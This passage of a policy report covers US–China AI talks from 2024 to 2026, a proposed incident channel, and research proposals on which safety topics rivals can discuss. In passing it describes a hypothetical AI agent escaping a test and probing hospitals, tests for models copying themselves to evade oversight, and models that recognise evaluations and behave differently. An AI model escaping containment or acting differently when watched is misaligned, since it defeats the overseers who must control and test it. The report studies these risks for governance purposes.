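If the American partner is NASA, the exchange is barred unless staff describe it, consult the FBI, certify that there is no risk and wait at least 30 days. If the partner is another agency with a suitable protocol under the science agreement, the exchange fits an existing framework, and reviewers mainly have to check that it stays within basic research. Using machine learning to analyse the storm would hardly affect NASA's certification, which concerns what China would gain from this one activity. It could matter a lot under the science agreement, because a reviewer may decide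 that the project has become AI research.

The Wolf Amendment's ban led NASA staff to exclude astronomers whom the law did not cover, and it has made regular cooperation too much trouble to attempt. The science agreement's broad permission let hundreds of patents go to one side before anyone counted them. China signed the science agreement and can object if the United States ignores its terms, but it had no say in the Wolf Amendment.

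The difference has been shrinking since 2024, because American agencies now review projects under both before they start. It may soon shrink further, because in July 2026 the National Science Foundation decided to replace case-by-case approval with a full ban on work with restricted entities and their employees, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*.

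The White House budget office has proposed a much broader rule for federal research grants. *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper's summary of *Washington Post* reporting, says the rule would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment to every federal agency and all federally funded scientists. The proposal drew nearly half a million public comments. The *Post* analysed 50,000 of them and found about 88% negative, though people who dislike a rule are more likely to comment. The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026, when *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) reported on opposition from universities and scientists.

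The science agreement could remain in force under such a rule, but American scientists would have little money they could use for it. The Wolf Amendment lets NASA certify an exception. Unless the new rule includes a workable equivalent, other agencies could not continue even exchanges as limited as the one involving Mars data.

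## US–China government talks on AI, 2024–2026

The science agreement that the United States and China renewed in December 2024 excludes AI. The two governments have discussed AI in separate track 1 talks, which began in Geneva in May 2024, lapsed for two years and resumed in 2026. So far officials have mostly exchanged views. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that American and Chinese specialists were sharing methods or data in these talks the way their nuclear laboratories did in the 1990s.

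### Risk and safety, but not chips

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They signed no agreement on AI, and each government published its own account of the meeting. In the American account, the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer. The Chinese account listed a dialogue on AI among several areas of cooperation, without limiting it to risk. Xi also complained about American export controls, which by then kept the most advanced AI chips out of China, but neither account listed the controls as a subject for the AI talks.

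The Geneva meeting took place on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from agencies responsible for science and industry.

American officials set limits beforehand, telling reporters that the talks would cover risk and safety, that the US was not offering technical collaboration, and that its restrictions on technology exports were not negotiable. China had not agreed to exclude the restrictions from discussion, and its delegates objected to them at the meeting, but the American limit kept chips out of any bargain. The Americans in turn complained about China's misuse of AI. The delegations issued no joint statement.

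Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported in nearly identical words that the leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI. A newsletter article from May 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva meeting with producing this agreement.

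The United States gave up little because it had already publicly made a similar commitment in 2022. The commitment covers only the final decision to launch. A president could keep it and still order a launch because an AI system analysing radar data had wrongly reported an incoming missile. To decide which uses of AI before the launch decision are too dangerous, the two countries would need specialists who understand both AI and warning systems. The leaders announced no group to do that work, and their governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

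### The restart announced in May 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Guo named no topics, participants or dates in the remarks published in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

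Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, counted talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a wider agenda when he said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

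Bessent's topic, keeping powerful AI models away from criminals, resembles the nuclear security work of the 1990s, in which rivals cooperated against thieves who threatened both. It is more contentious in AI because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, while most leading American companies keep theirs private. A serious effort might therefore require China to restrict models that its companies now give away. The new restrictions could fall mostly on China, even though the danger appears to be shared.

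Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but the first session came about eighteen weeks after the summit. In July the expected agenda included the risks of the most capable models and the tensions caused by competition, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) also listed the protection of intellectual property. American officials accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

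Asia Times reported that many Chinese commentators believed that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced.

### One sentence in a trade statement

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Vice-premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, led the American side. The official Chinese account, published in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in a single sentence, which reports that the teams discussed it. At the session, the Americans proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes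 mistrust as an obstacle to the idea, but also reports that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management.

China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", the series of meetings where the two countries negotiate tariffs. It also said follow-up would go through the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

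This arrangement makes it harder to keep AI safety separate from other disputes. The Americans had tried to separate AI risk from technology restrictions in Geneva, but the people discussing AI risk in New York were also negotiating over trade. Either side could therefore more easily delay a safety measure to win concessions on tariffs or chips. The official texts from September omit chip controls and intellectual property without explicitly excluding them.

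### Two texts from the September summit

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, after which both governments published lists of results. The White House published its list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has eight items, and AI is the seventh.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
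|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

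*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages together. They match so closely that officials probably agreed on common wording that each government then adapted.

The most important difference is over the name. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use the phrase. When asked about this, a foreign ministry spokesperson stopped well short of adopting the term. *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the spokesperson's reply that China respected the American choice.

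Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but researchers normally reserve the term for AI that far surpasses humans at almost everything. If an ordinary AI agent broke into a power company's network, an official using the researchers' definition could argue that this was not an "SI incident". The two governments could remove this ambiguity with a short shared glossary. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had recommended talks on terminology in May.

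Both governments also described the dialogue in ways that fitted their wider policies. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI together. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he added that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". He was probably alluding to American technology restrictions, though he did not name them.

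Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office (OSTP), warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes this warning and notes that the White House text does not define an incident. Neither text names the participants.

### What Bessent and China said in November

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the topics on 10 November, at a New York gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He said the dialogue would cover assessing advanced models before release, maintaining human oversight, and warning each other quickly of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). In May he had spoken mainly of keeping models from non-state actors.

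Assessing models before release would require engineers to decide which tests to run and what counts as a dangerous result. It would also risk unintended disclosure. If American specialists explained in detail how they test whether a model can attack a particular kind of network, their Chinese counterparts could infer what American models can already do.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump gave no details and that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The same phrase appears in the headline of an article about the September talks, *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).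 Human control is therefore the clearest overlap between China's account and Bessent's list. China's published statements have otherwise been more general than his, with more about misuse than about model testing.

The two governments remained in dispute over chips. BigGo Finance also reported that the United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

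The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026).

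A rule requiring human involvement in every military decision differs from a rule about "major" actions. Some warships have guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly. If AI controlled such a gun, the first rule would seem to forbid automatic fire, but the second might allow it.

Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The 2024 commitment was narrower, since it concerned only nuclear weapons, but firmer, because both governments had published it in almost the same words.

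Both September texts had promised another exchange under the dialogue by the end of November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether their officials also held a working session there.

### Who does the technical work

Critics of the talks say that the governments have sent diplomats and finance officials when they should have sent engineers. The public evidence largely supports them. Foreign policy and national security officials led the Geneva delegations, although some of the Chinese agencies present had technical responsibilities. All three people named in the official account of the New York talks were economic or trade officials. The governments have not published full lists of participants, so engineers may have attended.

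In the laboratory programme with China, a steering committee of scientists worked under the interagency group. Neither government appears to have announced an equivalent technical working group for the AI talks.

American law may make such a group harder to set up. OSTP would be a natural office to host it, but the Wolf Amendment covers OSTP as well as NASA, and its "no risk" standard would be hard to meet for open-ended technical work. The Treasury is under no such rule, though this may not be why Bessent leads the talks, since he was already meeting He Lifeng regularly about trade.

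The engineers who know most about a leading AI model usually work for the company that built it, whereas a nuclear laboratory director could send government employees to a workshop. Officials planning an AI workshop would have to decide whether rival companies should attend together and whether each could hear what the others disclosed.

Starting with senior officials has a reasonable defence. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, argued at an October event that official talks matter because they show Chinese participants that they have permission from the top. At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding either side to restraints. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) reports both views.

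The two arguments are compatible. Chinese engineers are unlikely to speak freely before their government has approved the subject, and high-level approval produces little unless someone then does the work.

### Insight, signatures and terms

Some former American officials favour the talks mainly for what the United States can learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Hecker made much the same case for visiting China's nuclear laboratories. The United States can learn from the talks without reaching an agreement, but what it learns depends on who attends. A vice-premier can convey which dangers worry Beijing but is unlikely to know how well a Chinese company tests its models, and an American treasury secretary might not recognise a revealing answer. China also learns from the talks, so this argument is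 strongest if the United States has less to reveal than China. That is doubtful, because the United States has the strongest models.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, advises the United States to talk to China about AI but to sign nothing. One reason for caution is that nobody yet has a reliable way to check whether a country is keeping a promise about AI. James Lewis, a former American negotiator with China who is now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, said at the October event that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI, citing differences in how the two countries see the risks and a lack of data. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

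The United States acted roughly in line with this advice in September, when the two governments published parallel lists instead of signing an agreement on AI. But a signed agreement need not limit what either country builds. The 1994 warhead safety agreement between the United States and Russia set rules for handling sensitive documents without changing either arsenal. A similar agreement on AI could set rules for who may see the details of an incident and whether they may pass them on. Without one, engineers have little idea what will happen to anything they reveal. R Street's advice makes sense for agreements that limit AI development, but it is too broad if it also rules out an agreement on procedure.

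Several Chinese scholars also want a narrow agenda. Xiao calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and prefers specific areas where both countries clearly share a risk. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, would limit the talks to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and the use of AI in nuclear command. She wants this limit partly to prevent AI security from being used as "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers.

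Cai also insists on reciprocity. She supports exchanging methods for evaluating models and reporting incidents, but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which collects these views, notes that they are not official policy. Still, they show how talks on one of Bessent's topics could fail. Cai would presumably object if the United States asked Chinese companies to pass a set of tests it had already settled on. She would have less reason to object if the two sides explained and compared how they test for the same danger.

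Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, wants to build on the nuclear commitment of 2024. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and proposes that the two countries agree on red lines and more detailed ways of assessing the risks. This would begin to address the uses of AI before the final decision, which the commitment did not cover. It would also require both militaries to reveal something about how they use AI, so the subject is much more sensitive than the incidents and fraud on Cai's list.

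### How the incident channel might work

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks so far, but the governments have published almost nothing about its design. They have not said what should trigger a message, who would send it or how much technical detail it could contain.

The American proposal in New York covered incidents that threaten national security. Sheehan suggested instead covering incidents that are crossing borders or might do so. The two criteria would often cover different incidents. If an AI agent disabled an American air defence radar without touching a foreign network, the incident would threaten national security but might not cross a border, and the Pentagon would be very reluctant to tell China about it. If an AI-run fraud spread from Shanghai to Los Angeles, it would cross a border without threatening either state, and the two governments would find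 it much easier to tell each other about it.

A high threshold could also leave the channel unused for years, so that nobody knows how to use it in an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in the full title of *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Regular messages about minor incidents could build that habit. Chan recommends "selective sharing", in which the two sides start by sharing limited information about incidents of concern, including some that are already public. These early messages would disclose little and show each side how the other responds.

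The channel is most needed in the kind of case Xiao describes, where a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and began probing Chinese hospitals, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect American intelligence. A quick message could prevent retaliation, but the American government would have to admit an embarrassing failure, and China would have to believe it, even though a government that had launched such an attack could send the same message. The explanation would be more credible if it came with information that helped the hospitals defend themselves.

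It is also unclear who would send the message. The Treasury negotiated the channel, but the company involved would normally be the first to learn of an escaped agent, and it would have to tell a government body that could judge the danger. In the United States, that body could be the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. In China, the commerce ministry handles the trade talks, while other agencies regulate AI and the internet.

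According to the Chinese text of September, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. If nobody knew whether a drone had malfunctioned or attacked, officials might send different explanations through the two channels. The governments need to decide which channel takes priority.

A message also helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two defence ministers. An AI agent can spread within minutes, so a channel that requires approval from senior leaders may be too slow. Each side could instead keep a technical officer on duty with authority to acknowledge a message and ask basic questions.

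Deciding how much detail to share is the hardest part. In the hospital example, American officials could safely give the time of the escape and the internet addresses the agent was using. These facts would help Chinese engineers block the agent and would reveal almost nothing about how the company built its model, much as a table of orbital positions reveals little about a spacecraft.

The agent might also be exploiting a software flaw nobody else knew about. If American officials described the flaw, the hospitals could close it, but Chinese intelligence could use it against still-unprotected American computers. If they said nothing, the agent might keep spreading. They could offer a partial solution, such as advice to switch off the vulnerable feature, without explaining how the attack works. But a skilled engineer could search that feature for the flaw, so even this advice would help China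 find it.

Officials cannot hold an ordinary national security review during such an emergency. They could do most of it beforehand by approving a standard form. The form would separate facts the duty officer may always send, such as times and addresses, from those that need permission from a named official, who would have an hour to decide. Lawyers would have to check the form against export control law before it was approved. Loral had no quick way to get permission when its engineers reviewed the failed Chinese rocket in 1996, and it sent its report without permission.

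## Proposals for which AI safety topics rivals can discuss

The American and Chinese governments have announced broad subjects for their AI talks without saying what engineers may tell each other. Researchers at universities and think tanks have proposed lists of topics that specialists from the two countries could discuss at acceptable risk. Most favour common safety standards and some way of reporting incidents. They disagree about testing models for dangerous abilities, which is one of the subjects Washington wants to discuss.

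### Why AI topics are hard to separate

INTELSAT's members could share ground stations while the United States withheld rockets. Few AI topics can be separated so cleanly, because many methods that make a model safer also make it more useful. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. This makes the model more likely to refuse dangerous requests, but also better at following ordinary instructions. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), developers can use the same method to instil any set of values, including Chinese Communist Party ideology.

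Some of the benefits to performance are harder to foresee. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, mainly to check whether it is safe. RAND notes that in a few cases discoveries from this research have inspired more efficient model designs. These designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of computing power, such as Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips. A joint interpretability project could therefore unintentionally weaken American export controls.

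Knowledge about AI is also easy to share as text and code. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction "think step by step", which significantly improved the performance of language models on many tasks. An engineer could mention a technique like this during a coffee break, and a colleague could use it immediately. One such remark would not give away a whole programme, because training a leading model still takes chips and a great deal of practical experience. But a reviewer who checks only slides and equipment will miss a lot of what is shared in conversation.

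Much of the sensitive knowledge belongs to companies. IAPS points out that AI developers, like governments, may worry that their employees will reveal internal achievements. An engineer's slides might need review by a company lawyer for trade secrets and by a government reviewer for military secrets, because each may not recognise what the other is looking for.

### Four risks and four areas of research

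Bucknall and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper because few of the existing tools for managing work with rivals take account of the particular technology. They describe four risks of cooperating on AI safety:

- It could advance AI in general, including abilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands.
- It could help the rival more and so reduce the leading country's advantage.
- It could expose sensitive information. To estimate what AI-driven attacks might do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know the grid's weak points.
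- It could give a partner openings for harm, such as hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

They apply these risks to four areas of research and conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They base this ranking on argument and examples, not measurements.

**Verification methods** let one side check the other's claims. If a company says it trained a model on a particular set of documents, confirming or refuting that is verification, whereas finding out from scratch what the company used is an assessment. Verification is less likely to improve anyone's models because it mostly tests what one side has already stated. For example, a method for checking how much computing power a training run used does not help anyone train a better model. The warhead-checking device at Los Alamos, which gave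 only a yes-or-no result, worked on a similar principle.

Each side is more likely to trust a verification tool it helped to build. But inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may also learn about its security systems, much as American visitors to China's nuclear test tunnels learned about the rock. A partner could also build a flaw into the tool and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find faults in them.

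Verification also looks safe to discuss partly because much of it is still far from practical use. Methods for proving mathematically that software meets a specification do not yet work for language models, and ways of verifying the use of computing power are at an early stage. The risks could grow once there is a working device to install in a data centre.

**Protocols** are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They suit discussion between rivals because they mostly record what both sides already know. Two countries can agree that a developer should store its weights in protected hardware without revealing how their own companies do it. Bucknall and colleagues see the main danger as political, since states and companies often use standards bodies to promote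 their own interests.

They see little opening for direct harm because people writing a protocol do not touch anyone's AI systems. But a protocol that requires a particular tool could carry a hidden weakness, as an encryption standard once did. In 2005 and 2006, after lobbying by the US National Security Agency, international and American standards bodies adopted Dual EC, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. Anyone who knew the hidden relationship between two of its built-in values could predict those numbers.

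**Infrastructure** means the computers and software that safety researchers use. General testing software carries little risk. A network of government AI safety institutes has used two packages, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, in a joint exercise. A shared computing centre would be much riskier, because a partner could tamper with it or use it to build harmful systems.

**Evaluations** measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves. They often depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and the same techniques can make the model more useful to an attacker. A numerical score for a dangerous ability also gives a target to anyone who wants that ability. A joint test may require rivals to give each other access to their models and systems. Other evaluations are much less sensitive, such as checking whether a model makes false statements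 in several languages or whether its training data included the test questions.

Risk can therefore vary more within an area than between areas. An official who approved "protocols" and barred "evaluations" might allow a detailed discussion of how to guard model weights while blocking a harmless comparison of translation errors. Bucknall and colleagues do not recommend avoiding the two harder areas. They also did not try to weigh the benefits of cooperation, so a topic they consider safe may be one from which nobody would learn much.

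Their description of states' own review processes as opaque is based on contacts with experts, not a survey, but that opacity limits all the published proposals. Outsiders who propose topics for governments cannot see what reviewers have refused in the past, so they can only reason about what a reviewer ought to refuse.

### Topics that rivals could discuss, or already care about

IAPS published its list in May 2024 for unofficial, or track 2, dialogues. It covers AI governance at the company, national and international levels, keeping dangerous AI from third countries, how AI could cause a catastrophe, technical safety methods and model evaluations. Most of these topics are low-risk only if participants stick to public information. For example, a discussion of how AI accidents might happen is harmless if it draws on published papers, but it could reveal a lot if an engineer describes what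 went wrong with an unreleased model.

For technical work, IAPS picked three fields that are unlikely to make models much more capable:

- keeping AI systems safe when they interact with one another
- preventing them from seeking power or resources they don't need
- detecting when they behave abnormally

The first has a particularly good case for cooperation, because an accident could involve systems from several countries that were safe on their own.

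Even the choice of topic can reveal information. If participants from one country keep raising AI-designed biological weapons, the others may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its models have become better at designing them. News that a company has begun testing for a particular danger can have the same effect. IAPS left out the risk that a dialogue makes it easier for spies to approach participants, although that was the Cox committee's best argument against the nuclear exchanges.

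RAND is more restrictive, suggesting that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether. It compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. American officials similarly worried that giving Pakistan warhead locks might lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness, because it would have better control over them. Likewise, China might put a somewhat safer but still unreliable AI system into military use sooner. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods themselves, but thinks that even a few months' delay could matter.

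The talks RAND proposes would instead cover risk management, incident reporting and red lines, meaning agreed points at which a model's abilities or behaviour call for greater concern. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of it. RAND also wants American and Chinese experts to build relationships before they need them. These aims conflict somewhat, because the trust between American and Russian weapons scientists grew out of technical work, and engineers who discuss only procedures may not learn enough about each other's judgement to cooperate in an emergency.

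Another approach is to look for subjects that both countries already care about. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, collected 44 policy and company documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. Bilingual researchers read them line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy they mentioned. They then graded the overlap between the two countries on each subject as strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if it agreed partly but with important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different views.

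| Overlap | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strong | Telling users how a system works; reliability; using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous abilities; model evaluations; deliberate attempts to make a model fail; labelling AI-generated content |
| Weak | Privacy; legal liability; risk assessments |

Overlap on dangerous abilities, for example, was only moderate because Chinese and American assessments covered different risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, included hazardous chemicals in its safety tests, but as a type of forbidden content alongside gambling and pornography, so it was mainly testing what a model says. President Biden's 2023 order on AI focused on whether a model would make it easier for someone to develop a weapon than without AI. Two governments could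 therefore both report that they test for chemical risks and mean different things.

The study's main weakness is its age. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive branch documents, particularly Biden's order, which President Trump has since revoked. Chinese policy has changed too. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for seven kinds of serious risk, and in September the Chinese authorities published a framework that covers AI-assisted weapons and loss of human control. These Chinese developments may well have increased the overlap on dangerous abilities, while American officials became less inclined to talk about "safety". Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that common ground does not show where a dialogue would be most valuable.

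The most detailed agenda for the current government talks comes from the Brookings Institution. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to share what they know, without bargaining. The experts would start with three dangers: AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with making or using biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. For each, the two sides would compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the risk.

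MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls, any American pressure on China to restrict its open-source models, and Chinese access to American models. China would then not have to defend its openness, nor the United States its chip policy. A Chinese think tank has already asked Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown software flaws, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. MacCarthy and Schonander do want the two sides to discuss how to secure open-source models, because users who download a model can remove its developer's safeguards.

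### The dispute over testing for dangerous abilities

The proposals differ most over whether rivals should discuss how to test a model for abilities that someone could use as a weapon. IAPS says engineers could share technical details of tests for evasive abilities, which would help a model escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to another computer. It says they should be much more careful with tests for offensive abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, because these tests often involve deliberately drawing the ability out of the model.

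Another reason for caution, according to RAND, is that developers can use a cyberattack test to train a model. If a test contains a hundred realistic break-in problems, a company could train its model on them and make it better at cyberattacks.

Others are more willing to share. MacCarthy and Schonander make pre-release testing central to their agenda, and Siddiqui and colleagues recommend it for government talks. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* suggests exchanging the best methods for testing whether models help with biological or chemical weapons, which is close to what IAPS would withhold. In June 2026 China Daily quoted a Chinese commentator who listed model safety testing among a few shared risks on which the two countries could cooperate.

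*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) takes a position in between. It reports on a May 2026 meeting that drew participants from 13 countries, including the United States and China. It names risk evaluations among the areas of mutual interest and cites Bucknall and colleagues in support, although they counted evaluations among the harder areas.

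The proposals disagree partly because they judge topics by different standards. IAPS and RAND ask what a discussion would leak, so they are comfortable with red lines, which two governments can agree on without describing any technique. MacCarthy and Schonander are more concerned with what the governments would have to promise, so they would leave red lines until the two sides trust each other more. They see testing methods as an easier topic because sharing a method commits neither side to anything, although sharing a good one often reveals sensitive technical information.

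IAPS and RAND have the stronger argument about the contents of offensive tests. MacCarthy and Schonander do not explain how experts could compare their best methods for finding a dangerous ability without teaching each other how to bring it out. But refusing to discuss such tests at all would be a mistake. If China reported that a model had passed a cyberattack test, American officials would need to know roughly what the test involved before the result could reassure them.

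Sharing tests of evasive abilities is more useful than it was in 2024, and probably also riskier. Models now sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Casper and colleagues report that Claude 4.6 remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, could not treat its results as reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched what its developers intended. Both countries need a solution. But IAPS had warned that methods for testing whether a model can act independently might help people build better AI agents, and agents have since become a major business.

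The proposals agree more on incidents. Bucknall and colleagues favour a common definition, and RAND would compare reporting systems. IAPS's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a light but formal arrangement for notifying the other side and sharing information. Its researchers expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, and see roughly equal terms as the best protection. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because some people worked on more than one of the proposals. Siddiqui helped lead the Bucknall paper and advised IAPS on its topic list. Mindermann worked on the Bucknall paper and the Singapore document.

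### A one-page scope for cyberattack tests

The disagreement is easier to handle if officials break a test into parts and decide on each part separately. The illustrative scope below, which neither government has proposed, covers a three-day workshop for six engineers from each country. The workshop aims to make the two countries' tests of cyberattack ability comparable. The engineers may use only models that anyone can already download and a simulated network that does not copy a real one.

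| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and report forms, such as what counts as a successful break-in | Permitted | Each side can understand the other's results without learning how to attack anything |
| Statistics, such as how many times to repeat a test | Permitted | The same methods apply to harmless tasks |
| Published tests and published results | Permitted | Both sides already have them |
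| New test problems for the simulated network | Needs approval | A developer could use them to train a model, so a specialist should check each one first |
| Ways to tell whether a model has recognised a test | Needs approval | Both sides need them, but an example could reveal how an unreleased model behaves |
| Prompts, tools or extra training that make a model a better attacker | Excluded | The listener could use them directly |
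| Results from unreleased models | Excluded | They show how advanced a country or company is |
| Unpatched software flaws and details of real networks | Excluded | They could help someone carry out a real attack |

The permitted items deal with real problems. Suppose a model breaks into the simulated network in one run out of ten, on average. If engineers run the test ten times, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that they will see no successes and report that the model can't break in. With thirty runs, the chance falls to about 4%. Two governments that use different numbers of runs could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

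The exclusions would make a low test score harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues recommend that a test report record how the testers drew out the model's abilities, because the result depends heavily on this. Under the illustrative scope, the form could include a heading for this, but the engineers would have to leave it blank for any method that is not already public.

Comparing scores can also reveal how good each team is at bringing out a model's abilities, even if neither describes its methods. If the American team gets a public model to succeed in 60% of its runs, while the Chinese team manages only 20% with the same model and problems, the gap suggests that the Americans have better methods. To avoid revealing this, the scope could require both teams to use the same published instructions and tools. The test would then show less about the worst an expert attacker could do, but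 the results would be comparable.

Someone will also raise a subject not in the table. An engineer might ask how the other laboratory stops an AI agent from escaping the simulated network onto the internet. The answer could prevent an accident, but a detailed one would show where the laboratory's defences are weak. Because the table lists only permitted subjects, the engineers would have to wait for approval to discuss this one. A reviewer on each side who is available throughout the workshop could allow a general answer the same day, whereas a committee might take months.

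### Whether to copy the nuclear programme

One proposal is to model AI safety exchanges on the US–China laboratory programme of the 1990s, in which officials approved the subjects and participants, and specialists planned and ran the work. This division of labour makes sense for AI because engineers would know what their governments allowed, and officials would not have to attend discussions they could not follow. Regular meetings on modest subjects would also let the two sides get to know each other before an emergency.

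In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) also suggest bringing back some of the original programme's participants. They want American national laboratories to help organise unofficial AI dialogues with more technical experts. The laboratories have long experience of hosting foreign scientists under government rules, but their record is mixed. Sandia took part in the original programme, and its Chinese visitors in the mid-1990s rarely had background checks. Camp and Bachman work at Sandia, so they are recommending a role for their own employer.

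A serious objection is that most of the engineers work for private companies, which can decline to take part and have commercial reasons to do so even when the national security risk is small. Officials would also find it hard to judge which of a company's methods are safe to share without seeing them first, and the company may not want to show them.

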